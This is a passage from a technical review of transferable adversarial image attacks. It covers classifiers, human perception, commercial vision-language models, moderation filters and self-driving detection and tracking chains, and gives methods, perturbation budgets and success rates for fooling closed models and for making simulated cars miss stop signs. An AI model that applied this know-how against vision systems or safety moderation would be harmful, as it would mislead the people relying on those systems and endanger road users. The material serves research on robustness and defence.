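In this form, which Wang and colleagues give, the gradient at xₖ cancels out and leaves the average over its neighbours. For example, if the gradient for one value is −1 at the current image and 2, 3, 1 and 2 at four neighbours, then V is 3 and the sum is 2. The attack therefore raises the value, although the gradient at the image itself is negative.

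The gradient relevance attack also uses neighbouring gradients and penalises values whose gradient changes sign from one iteration to the next. It reaches 46.3% on ViT. MEF, the best of the gradient-based attacks, searches for a region where the loss is high throughout, so that a small difference between the two models' losses matters less.

Input transformation attacks average over altered copies of the image instead:

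G = (1/N) × Σ ∇L(Tᵢ(xₖ), y)

Each Tᵢ is a random change such as resizing, shifting or rotating, and G replaces the gradient in the momentum rule. Expectation over transformation uses the same average, but to make the perturbation work from different viewpoints rather than on different models. The earliest method of this kind in the benchmark randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size, which raises the rate on ViT from 14.5% to 27.5%. Later methods cut the image into blocks and transform each block separately, or learn which transformations to combine.

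Averaging over many shifted copies would take many gradient computations. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) describes a shortcut that blurs a single gradient with a Gaussian kernel, for example one of 15 by 15 pixels. In the benchmark, this barely helps against ViT (15.3%) and does worse than momentum alone against Swin (19.0%). But against DiffPure, a defence that cleans each image before classifying it, the success rate rises from 13.3% to 32.3%. In the 2019 paper, blurring combined with random resizing and four surrogates fooled eight defences of the time at an average rate of 82%.

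OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, applies both transformations and random perturbations while computing its gradients. It fools ViT on 90.6% of images with a convolutional network as its only surrogate, so a difference in architecture is much less of an obstacle than the early results suggest. However, the amount of computation in ten iterations varies between attacks. An attack that averages 20 gradients per iteration does 20 times as much work as plain iteration, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report the amount of computation.

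### Features, ensembles and generators

Some attacks replace the cross-entropy with a loss based on the network's intermediate layers, because different networks are thought to have more in common there than in their final scores. The feature importance-aware attack, for example, solves

minimise Σ wⱼ × Fⱼ(x)

where Fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j in a chosen layer. The weight wⱼ is the gradient with respect to that feature, averaged over copies of the image with random parts masked out. Averaging favours features that matter whichever part is missing, and the attack then weakens them. Starting from ResNet-50, it fools VGG-16 more often than momentum does (71.2% against 57.9%) but ViT slightly less often (12.6% against 14.5%). A later version, BFA, tries to separate the features that only the surrogate relies on from those that other models also use, and reaches 52.7% on ViT.

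Ensemble attacks use several surrogates and differ in what they average. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities, while later attacks average the raw scores or the losses. Suppose three surrogates give the chosen label a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%. The average probability is 74.5%, for a loss of only 0.29, so fooling the fourth surrogate would reduce the loss only a little. The average of the four separate losses is 1.16, nearly all of it from the fourth surrogate. Averaging probabilities may be why the images of Liu and colleagues sometimes failed to fool even the networks used to make them.

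With four convolutional surrogates, simple averaging fools ViT on 32.2% of images and Swin on 65.3%, about twice the rates for momentum with ResNet-50 alone. The same approach almost always fails in targeted attacks on transformers. ViT never outputs the chosen label, and the other three transformers output it for less than 1% of images. Liu and colleagues' rates of 11% to 46% were for transfer among convolutional networks, with larger distortions.

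Better transformations help transfer more than extra surrogates do. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, L2T, which learns a combination of transformations at each iteration, makes ViT output the attacker's chosen label on 41.5% of images and Swin on 84.3%. Targeted attacks ran for 300 iterations in these tests.

A generator attack trains a separate network, the generator, to produce perturbations that fool a classifier or push the classifier's features far from their normal values. Training uses many images, but the trained generator needs only one pass per image and no gradient, so it could suit an attacker who has to act quickly. The best generator in the benchmark, LTP, fools ViT on 53.5% of images and Swin on 94.1%.

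### Newer attacks that lose to older ones

Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks do worse than older ones. Variance tuning reaches 31.9% on ViT, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM reach 13.2% and 15.1%. MaskBlock, one of the latest transformation attacks, reaches 17.0%, compared with 27.5% for random resizing. The alignment network attack builds on momentum but averages 38.2% over all 13 networks and defences, while momentum alone averages 38.3%.

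They blame unfair comparisons. Some papers omitted strong earlier methods, and others compared a transformation attack only with gradient-based attacks, which are generally weaker. Different versions of the same network can also distort comparisons. The torchvision software library has updated its ResNet weights, and the new ones are more robust, so two papers that both report attacks on "ResNet-50" may have attacked different models. Some studies also don't round the perturbed images to whole brightness levels.

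The ensemble results are even less favourable to new methods than Wang and colleagues suggest. They conclude that attacks which adjust the surrogates' weights or regularise their gradients outperform simple averaging, but only one of the four they name does so in their results, scoring 67.1% overall against 66.8% for averaging. The other three score 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. MBA, which samples many variants of a surrogate, improves on averaging by more, scoring 74.1%.

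A benchmark with fixed settings can be unfair to an attack that needs different ones, so a low score does not prove that the attack is useless. It is still a good reason to doubt a claimed improvement based on the inventors' own comparison.

### Why perturbations transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what transfer should depend on if the loss is roughly linear within the budget. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation for the surrogate has length ε and points along the surrogate's gradient. Adding it to the victim's input raises the victim's loss by about

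ε × ‖∇L_victim‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with the victim's own weights would have an angle of zero and raise the loss by ε × ‖∇L_victim‖. The cosine, which they call gradient alignment, is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. The length of the victim's gradient matters too, since a model whose loss changes slowly is hard to fool from any surrogate.

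The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the surrogate were retrained on a fresh sample of data. If the peaks of the loss would move, an attack that climbs one of them is unlikely to find the same peak in the victim. Smoother surrogates should therefore work better.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, using support vector machines, small neural networks and other classifiers. They trained the surrogate and the victim on separate examples. For each type of classifier, they compared a more complex version with one that strong regularisation had kept simple and smooth. The smoother surrogates transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data, though their perturbations had to be larger. On the digits, alignment also correlated with the ratio of the victim's error under transfer to its error under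 a white-box attack.

Papernot and colleagues had found an early indication of this in their digit networks. The surrogate's and the victim's gradients had matching signs more often than expected by chance, mainly at the centre of the image, and adversarial examples transferred less well from surrogates whose gradient signs matched less often.

ImageNet networks are a harder test. Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of their five networks, and concluded that they are almost perpendicular. The gradients are still more aligned than two random directions in 150,528 dimensions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.003. By the formula, a transfer attack on these networks needs a budget 25 to 100 times that of a white-box attack. The smallest white-box perturbations that Carlini and Wagner found for ImageNet average about a fifth of a brightness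 step per value, so the transfer budget would be roughly 5 to 20 steps. Attacks do start to transfer widely in about that range, though the agreement is only rough because the loss is not linear over such distances.

Weak alignment could also explain why averaging works. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part and a private part, and the private parts are unrelated. A cosine of 0.03 then means the shared part makes up 3% of the squared length. If the surrogate's private part varies randomly between nearby images, averaging 20 gradients mostly cancels it and leaves the shared part intact, which raises the cosine to about 0.11. Momentum averages over steps, variance tuning over neighbouring images, transformation attacks over altered copies of the image, and ensembles over models. All four improve on plain iteration in the benchmark.

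Changing the surrogate can also improve transfer in the benchmark. AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack to make its loss smoother, which raises the success rate on ViT from 14.5% with momentum alone to 60.0%. DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients reflect the distribution of the data rather than the model's own peculiarities, and reaches 75.3%. GNP, which looks for points where the surrogate's gradient is small, reaches only 16.9%, so not every way of seeking a flat loss is effective.

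Wang and colleagues did not measure gradients, so their results are consistent with the gradient-alignment account but do not test it directly. ViT might resist transfer because its gradients point in different directions from ResNet-50's or because they are smaller, and success rates cannot distinguish the two. Success rates also do not show where the alignment comes from, though fragile features that several models learn from the same data would produce it.

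Similarity of architecture only partly explains how well attacks transfer between models. Liu and colleagues found that their ResNets did not consistently transfer better to one another than to other networks. In the benchmark, the ATT attack, using ViT as its surrogate, fools the transformer Swin on 81.6% of images and ResNet-50 on 61.1%. But it fools the convolutional VGG-16 on 79.7%, more often than it fools PiT, another transformer (68.3%).

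Models can also have similar decision boundaries even if their gradients at the original image differ. Liu and colleagues perturbed one photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, one of them VGG-16's gradient, and mapped where each of the five networks stopped labeling it correctly. These boundaries nearly coincided. Farther from the original image, the networks gave different labels, which would help explain why untargeted attacks transfer much better than targeted ones.

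### Transfer to people

If perturbations exploit patterns in the data, they might also influence people, who learn to recognise the same objects. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 volunteers in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed targeted perturbations on ten convolutional networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough to notice but too small to change what people see in the picture when they have time to look.

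Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further visual processing. The volunteers then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, some images carried the same perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but no longer lined up with the picture. Other images belonged to neither class, to test whether the perturbation could steer the choice between two wrong answers. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the perturbations influenced the volunteers' choices.

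Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report results from an experiment of this design, also with 38 people. The error rate was higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.66, a medium-sized effect. The two papers share several authors and the same design, so this may not be independent confirmation.

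Large perturbations might hide important parts of the image. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat and dog task, people still made more errors with the adversarial perturbation, 13.5% against 8.9% (d = 0.45). They accept that such obstruction could explain some of the effect.

Their later experiments avoid the problem. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither of the two classes, and each version was perturbed towards one of them, so damage to the picture could not favour either answer. Across three experiments with almost 400 people each, the choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted. The 95% confidence intervals for the bias were 3 to 5 percentage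 points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two, and larger perturbations had more influence. The bias appeared in all four groups of classes in each experiment.

Other studies of people and adversarial images have mostly used more obvious alterations. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone, found that people could often guess which label a network had given to images such as television-like static and collages of features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this means. In its experiments, agreement between people and networks was weak, varied greatly between images, and fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial clues such as colour.

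That objection is weaker for the paired photographs, where both versions look nearly identical and offer few such clues. But a bias of a few points in a task that forces people to choose is very different from the errors of a network that mislabels nearly every image. The perturbations that swayed people also tended to affect a network that was not used to make them. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared effect to statistical patterns in natural images rather than to the details of any one network.

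## Transfer to commercial vision-language models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their commercial vision-language models private, so an attacker who wants to avoid sending thousands of queries has to compute the perturbation on other models, usually a set of public image encoders. The perturbation then has to transfer to the company's encoder, and the language part has to relay the error into its answer. Published success rates combine the two steps, so they don't measure how often the perturbation fooled the encoder but the language part still gave a sensible answer.

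### Aiming at another photograph

A classifier has a fixed list of labels to aim at, but a vision-language model can answer with any text. Most attackers therefore aim at a second image. They choose a source photograph x, say of a dog, and a target photograph t, say of a bus, and solve

maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is a public encoder and cos is the cosine similarity between the two vectors it produces. The encoders are mostly versions of CLIP, which learned to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. Commercial encoders probably learned from similar material, which would help explain why the attack transfers.

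The researchers then ask the commercial model to describe the perturbed image and, separately, the target image. Another language model, the judge, scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the score passes a threshold.

Matching whole images in this way works poorly. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which got much better results by matching parts of images. At each of 300 steps, M-Attack crops a random region covering at least half of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size, and moves the crop's vector towards that of a random crop of the target, averaging over three CLIP encoders. Whole-image matching gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models, the same overfitting that plain iteration shows on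 classifiers.

At a budget of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 95 of 100 images against GPT-4o, 78 against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that reason before answering were about as vulnerable. The success rate was 94% on OpenAI's o1, while on Claude 3.7 it was 35% with reasoning and 37% without. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning does not help because it happens only in text, after the encoder has processed the image.

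Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack wastes much of its computation. When two crops overlap by less than 80%, their gradients have a cosine similarity below 0.1, even in the region they share. A vision transformer divides its input into a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift changes the contents of every patch and sharply alters the gradient. The gradients' similarity is close to zero between consecutive M-Attack steps, where the target crop also changes.

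Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops per step. If the average correlation between the crops' random errors is ρ and each error has variance σ², the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ρσ² × (K − 1)/K

where K is the number of crops. With ten crops and unrelated errors, the variance falls to a tenth. M-Attack-V2 also replaces most of the cropping of the target with two similar photographs from a public collection, and carries gradients over from earlier steps. The similarity between successive gradients rose to about 0.2. Averaging could account for all of this, since ten crops would raise a similarity of only 0.025 to about 0.2.

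M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two non-CLIP surrogates raised these rates to 73%, 75% and 99%. M-Attack-V2 also succeeded on 98% of images against OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Some of o3's answers mentioned odd visual artifacts but still described the target, so the language part had some evidence of tampering and passed on the error anyway.

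### Matching patches and varying the light

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They paired 1,000 source photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels, with 1,000 target photographs. For each pair, they ran the attack for 300 steps on five surrogates, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Three were CLIP models. The others were DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B.

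Their attack matches the whole-image vectors and also the patches. An encoder with patches of 16 by 16 pixels produces 196 patch vectors for an image of this size. The program sorts them into ten clusters, does the same for the target, and pairs up the clusters' average vectors by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move goods from one set of places to another. Each cluster has a tenth of the total weight to send, and the local loss is

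Σ Pᵢⱼ × (1 − Sᵢⱼ)

where Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between cluster i of the perturbed image and cluster j of the target, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight sent from one to the other.

Suppose each image has only two clusters. Cluster A of the perturbed image has a similarity of 0.7 with target cluster C and 0.2 with D, while cluster B has 0.3 with C and 0.4 with D. Pairing A with C and B with D gives an average dissimilarity (1 − similarity) of ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.45. The other pairing gives 0.75, so the attack mostly uses the first and changes the pixels to make those pairs more similar. But B has no good match and may be background. Jia and colleagues allow such clusters to be matched with less than their full share of the weight, which reduces their influence on the gradient.

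Each encoder's loss is the whole-image loss (1 minus the cosine similarity) plus twice the local loss. The program gives more weight to encoders whose similarity to the target has recently risen most. At every step, it makes five copies of the image with brightness multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. It multiplies each colour channel by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, then averages the gradients. This is meant to make the perturbation depend less on how a particular service processes images.

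Jia and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested each version on 100 pairs against six commercial models. The mean success rate was 85.5% for the full attack, 69.2% without patch matching and 67.5% without the changes in lighting. Admix, an older method that also makes five altered copies, reached 81.8% when it replaced the lighting changes, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging over altered copies rather than from the lighting itself. The evidence for the weighting rule is even weaker, since random weights (81.7%) did slightly better than equal ones (80.0%).

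They also prove that, under certain conditions, a step based on optimal transport moves the victim closer to the target than a step that matches every cluster equally with every other. One condition is that the victim's own gradients favour the correct pairs, which an outsider can't check on a closed model.

The table gives success rates in per cent on the full 1,000 pairs. It includes MPCAttack, another 2026 attack that combines different kinds of encoder. Jia and colleagues ran the tests for the last three rows in August 2026, without M-Attack.

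| Commercial model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9 | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | – | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The weakest attack in the comparison succeeded on at most 0.2% of pairs against any commercial model. The judge therefore almost never rates descriptions of unrelated photographs as similar, so lenient scoring does not explain the high success rates.

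### Whether newer models are harder to fool

The title of the M-Attack paper gives a success rate of over 90%, but the same attack reached only 28.5% on GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success, whereas Jia and colleagues required at least 0.5, so the drop does not by itself show that OpenAI's models became three times as robust. Both gave the judge the same scoring guide, which describes scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar" and scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details.

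Li and colleagues also ran a larger test, which allows a fairer comparison. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 95% with 100 images and 86.8% with 1,000. When they raised the threshold to 0.5, it fell to 61.4%. The larger test and higher threshold therefore account for about half of the drop from 95% to 28.5%, leaving the drop from 61.4% to 28.5% unexplained. The target photographs differed, but Jia and colleagues gave M-Attack five surrogates instead of three, which should have helped it. GPT-5.5 is probably harder to fool than GPT-4o was, though by much less than the drop from 95% to 28.5% implies.

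Unlike GPT models, Claude models became easier to fool. At the 0.5 threshold, M-Attack succeeded on 5.5% of images against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. The extra surrogates may explain some of this increase, but Zhao and colleagues also found a recent Claude model much easier to fool than recent GPT models. For Gemini, the rate fell from 44.4% on 2.0 Flash to 30.9% on 3.5 Flash. The models show no general trend towards robustness. GPT models have improved, but attacks have improved more, and the strongest now fools GPT-5.5 more often than M-Attack fooled GPT-4o at the same threshold.

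Small differences between models or attacks mean little when a test uses only 100 pairs. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 58%, 72% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna in experiments that appear to use the same settings. The attack by Jia and colleagues and two rival attacks all scored about 10 percentage points higher on 100 pairs than on 1,000. Because the rivals gained as much, the smaller set was probably easier, and the higher scores are unlikely to come from tuning the new attack on it.

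### What a successful attack looks like

Even a score of 0.5 allows a loose match. Li and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, which checks the model's description against keywords that people wrote for the target photograph, such as "kid, eating, cake". M-Attack-V2 got GPT-6 Astra to mention all the keywords for 20% of images and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 48%. By the judge's score, the success rates were 60% and 97%. So in many attacks that succeed by the judge's score, the model describes roughly the right subject but leaves out some of what the target photograph shows.

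At the budget of 16/255, people may notice the pattern on a plain background. On the more resistant models, success falls quickly as the budget shrinks. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images against the three GPT-6 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, and at 4/255, no attack exceeded 20%. Grok 4.7 was much less resistant, with a success rate of 98% at 8/255. These figures use the 0.3 threshold, so a stricter test would lower them.

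The images are also small. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as a 224-by-224 image. A service may shrink a photograph that large before encoding it, which could blur out a fine perturbation. An attacker who uploads the file can choose its size, so this matters mainly when the perturbation has to survive someone else's camera or website.

Jia and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, asking for a description of no more than 25 words. That limit leaves little room to express doubt, and a user who asked a specific question about the picture might get a more accurate answer. None of these tests gave the model a task in which a false description could cause harm, unlike the experiments on agents that act on what they see.

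### Image filters

A service could try to remove perturbations by filtering each image before passing it to the model. Jia and colleagues tested six filters on 100 pairs against the six commercial models from their main test. The table gives the mean success rates in per cent.

| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 55.7 | 80.3 |
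| Fewer brightness levels (16 per colour) | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5 | 73.7 |
| ComDefend | 37.0 | 61.8 |
| Median of each 3 by 3 block | 34.3 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | 29.7 | 58.7 |

ComDefend and DISCO are neural networks trained to clean perturbed images. DISCO was the most effective filter, but a simple median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood, did almost as well. JPEG compression, which many images undergo anyway, made little difference. Reducing brightness to 16 levels leaves them 17 steps apart, about the size of the perturbation budget, so rounding erases some changes but enlarges others to a full level.

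DISCO more than halved the success rate of M-Attack-V2 but cut the newer attack's success rate by less than a third. Neither attack accounted for a filter when generating its images. An adaptive attacker could include the filter among the transformations used during the search and would probably do better. Stronger filtering might stop more attacks, but it would also remove detail that the model needs. Jia and colleagues did not measure how the filters affect descriptions of clean photographs.

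### Reusable perturbations and better aim

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took perturbations that M-Attack had made for one set of photographs and added them to others. The success rate on GPT-4o was only 3.4%. They looked instead for a universal perturbation, which would make the model describe the chosen target whatever photograph it was added to.

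For each of 100 targets, a pattern was computed on 20 photographs and tested on 30 others. Each step of the computation compares the perturbed photograph with several views of the target, including one centred on the region where the surrogate's attention is highest. Patches that resemble some part of the target get more weight, since one pattern cannot suit every detail of every photograph. On new photographs, the pattern succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o, 56.7% against Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% against Claude. The best earlier universal method tested reached 38.0%, 36.8% and 10.9%.

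These rates use the lenient 0.3 threshold, and the average similarity score on GPT-4o was only 0.27. Computing the pattern from ten photographs instead of two raised its success rate on new photographs against GPT-4o from 9% to 42.3%. Lu and colleagues also learned a starting pattern from many different targets. From that start, 50 rounds of computation gave a success rate of 54.7%, slightly better than the 52.0% from 300 rounds with a blank start. An attacker could therefore prepare patterns for new targets with fairly little computation.

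Another way to improve transfer is to concentrate the perturbation on the parts of a photograph that matter most to vision-language models. To find these parts, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, cover random parts of the source image and ask a model to describe what remains. They also ask whether the target object is present, and give the model misleading hints that it is. The attack still computes all its gradients on surrogate models, but it takes larger steps and allows up to the full perturbation budget in regions where covering changes the answers most. Other regions get smaller steps and a smaller budget.

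The attacker can put these questions to the victim model or to an open model. Across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest success rate was 97% when the attacker questioned the victim and 93% with only an open model. This suggests that an attacker can learn much of what is useful about a closed model without querying it. These are the best results rather than averages, so they don't show that the method beats that of Jia and colleagues.

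### Images meant to break safety training

Adversarial images that make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse have been much less transferable than those that make it mistake a dog for a bus, for example. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that images optimised to break the safety training of some vision-language models seldom worked on others.

The difference in goals may explain why. To get a false description, the attacker only has to move the encoder's output close to what an ordinary photograph of a bus would produce, since every competent model describes such a photograph correctly. No ordinary photograph makes a model's safety training fail, so the attacker has no equivalent target. The perturbation has to exploit how a particular language model reacts to unusual encoder outputs, and another model may react differently. High success rates for false descriptions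 are therefore poor evidence that safety-breaking images would transfer equally well. False descriptions can still undermine safety measures, for example if a moderation system relies on a vision-language model and the perturbation makes it describe a banned picture as harmless.

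## Laboratory tests of perturbations passed on by unwitting components

Tests on commercial vision-language models measure only the final answer, but researchers who run every component themselves can follow an error from one stage to the next. In most of these experiments, the components work as designed and the attacker changes only the first one's input.

### How the effect grows, shrinks or dies

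Suppose a system has stages f₁ to fₙ, and each stage takes the previous one's output as its input. If the stages are smooth and the perturbation δ is small, the chain rule gives the change in the final output as roughly

Jₙ × … × J₂ × J₁ × δ

Each J is a Jacobian, a table of how fast each output of a stage changes with each input. If every stage has only one input and one output, each J is a single slope, and the slopes multiply. With slopes of 2, 3 and 0.1, a change of 0.01 grows to 0.02 and then 0.06 before the last stage shrinks it to 0.006. If any slope is zero, the change becomes zero at that stage.

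When the stages have several inputs and outputs, the direction of the perturbation matters too. Suppose the first stage turns two pixel values a and b into u = 10a and v = 2b, and the second computes 0.1u + 3v. An attacker who is limited to an L2 perturbation of 0.1 and wants to change the first stage's output as much as possible will change only a. That moves u by 1 but the final answer by only 0.1. The gradient for the whole chain is (0.1 × 10, 3 × 2), or (1, 6), so an attacker who follows it changes mostly b and moves the final answer by about 0.61. An attack can therefore have a large effect on one component but very little on the whole system.

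Many real stages change their output in jumps rather than smoothly. An object detector reports a car only if its confidence passes a threshold, say 0.5. A perturbation that lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.51 has no effect on later stages, but one that lowers it to 0.49 removes the car completely. Similarly, a small shift in the scores of a captioner, a model that describes images in words, either leaves the chosen word alone or replaces it. A small perturbation can therefore pass a large error to later stages, such as a missing car or a false sentence, instead of a slightly altered signal.

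In one special case the later stages don't matter at all. If an encoder E gives the perturbed image the same vector as some other image t, then

g(E(x + δ)) = g(E(t))

for every later stage g, whatever its task. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, used this to attack classifiers they had no access to, through ten public encoders, and on average between 61% and 100% of images got the intended label, depending on the datasets. Real vectors match only approximately, so the result still depends on how steep g is near E(t). The equation also fails if g has a second source of information, such as another camera or a written description.

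### Trackers that ignore brief errors

A stage with memory can filter out errors that would otherwise pass through. In a self-driving car, a detector draws a box around each object in each camera frame, and a tracker links the boxes over time. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied the most common tracker design. For each known object, the tracker predicts the next position from the current position and velocity, looks for the new box that overlaps most with the prediction, and updates its estimate. It starts a track only after the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes one only after a longer run of frames with no matching box. Earlier research recommended 0.2 seconds for the first limit and 2 seconds for the second, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

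So an attacker who wants to erase a tracked object must fool the detector on 60 frames in a row. If the frames are independent, an attack that works on 90% of them has a 0.9⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about 0.2%. At 98% per frame, the chance is about 30%. Jia and colleagues put the minimum per-frame success rate at 59/60, or 98.3%, and found no published attack that reached it. By this calculation, even an attack at that rate would succeed only 36% of the time. A 90% chance would require fooling the detector on 99.8% of frames.

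The 0.2% figure is for one particular run of 60 frames, and a longer drive offers more chances. But if the detector misses the object in 90% of frames, the average wait for 60 misses in a row is about 5,600 frames, or three minutes, and by then the car has normally passed the object. The assumption that frames are independent is more doubtful. Consecutive frames look alike, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next, and misses come in clusters. Long runs of misses are then more common than the formula predicts for the same average rate.

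The sixty-frame limit isn't universal either. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the driving system Apollo deletes a track after 6 missed frames and Autoware after 5. If each frame independently has a 90% chance of being missed, the probability of six misses in a row is 53%.

Jia and colleagues avoided the long run of misses by attacking the detector and the tracker together. Their perturbation, confined to a patch on the back of a car, makes the detector omit the correct box and draw a false one of similar size slightly to one side. The false box overlaps the tracker's prediction enough for the tracker to accept it, and the tracker then estimates that the car is moving sideways.

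Suppose the real box is 100 pixels wide and stationary, and the tracker requires an overlap of at least 30%, where overlap is the shared area divided by the total area. A false box 30 pixels to the right overlaps by 70/130, or 54%, so the tracker accepts it. If the tracker uses the full shift to update its estimate, it calculates that the car is moving at 30 pixels per frame and predicts a position 60 pixels from the real one. In the next frame the attack stops and the detector finds the real car again, but the overlap with the prediction is only 40/160, or 25%, so the tracker treats the real car as a new object. Real trackers blend each box with their own prediction, so the attack usually takes more than one frame.

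The attacker wants the false box as far from the prediction as possible without losing the match. In the paper's terms, the search for the shift s is

maximise M(box + s, track) subject to M(box + s, track) ≤ λ

where M is the cost of matching a box to a track, and λ is the highest cost the tracker accepts. A second condition keeps the false box overlapping with the patch, since perturbations affect nearby predictions most easily.

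After the attack stops, the false track continues for up to 60 frames, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it in 6 frames. A parked car can therefore appear to cut in front, which might cause an emergency stop, or a car ahead can appear to leave the lane. The tracker uses a velocity estimate to smooth over detection errors, but in this attack the estimate turns a brief error into one lasting two seconds.

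Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips they picked from 100 random ones in a public driving dataset, with YOLOv3 as the detector. On average, the attack succeeded after fooling the detector on two or three consecutive frames. With three frames, nearly all attacks succeeded, compared with at most 25% of attacks that only erased the box. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the tracker's measurement noise setting.

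These figures come from digitally altered recorded video, and an attack counted as successful if the real car's box no longer matched any track when the attack ended. The experiment did not test braking or steering. The two errors also differ in seriousness. A phantom car that lasts two seconds could well trigger hard braking, but a gap of 0.2 seconds would seldom cause a crash by itself, because a car at 50 km/h travels less than three metres in that time.

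### Whether the car still stops

Wang and colleagues tested the rest of the chain, including the planner that chooses a path and the controller that works the brakes. They paired three published attacks that hide stop signs with four detectors, in five combinations. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they ran a simulated car at 25 to 35 miles per hour and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match the rates they had measured.

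The best attack hid the stop sign from its detector 71.2% of the time on average, but none of the five combinations made the car run a stop sign. In each case, the detector found the sign often enough for the tracker to keep it before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time. At 30 miles per hour, that point is about 15 metres from the sign. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames.

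The 71.2% also greatly overstates the effect of altering the sign. It is the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the altered sign, averaged across all nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 missed even the unaltered sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. By the same measure, an unaltered stop sign would score about 66%. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one (76.2% against 71.3%).

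When a car approaches a sign at constant speed, the sign appears small in more frames than it appears large. Its size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so the number of frames in which it appears at size s is proportional to 1/s². For example, it appears 30 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears 60 pixels wide. The original attacks aimed at a wide range of sizes and treated them all as equally common. Wang and colleagues instead drew sizes from this distribution when computing the perturbation, and kept only those corresponding to distances between the braking distance and the farthest distance at which the detector normally detects a sign. The table shows the percentage of simulated runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

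| Detector | Speed (mph) | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| YOLOv3 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
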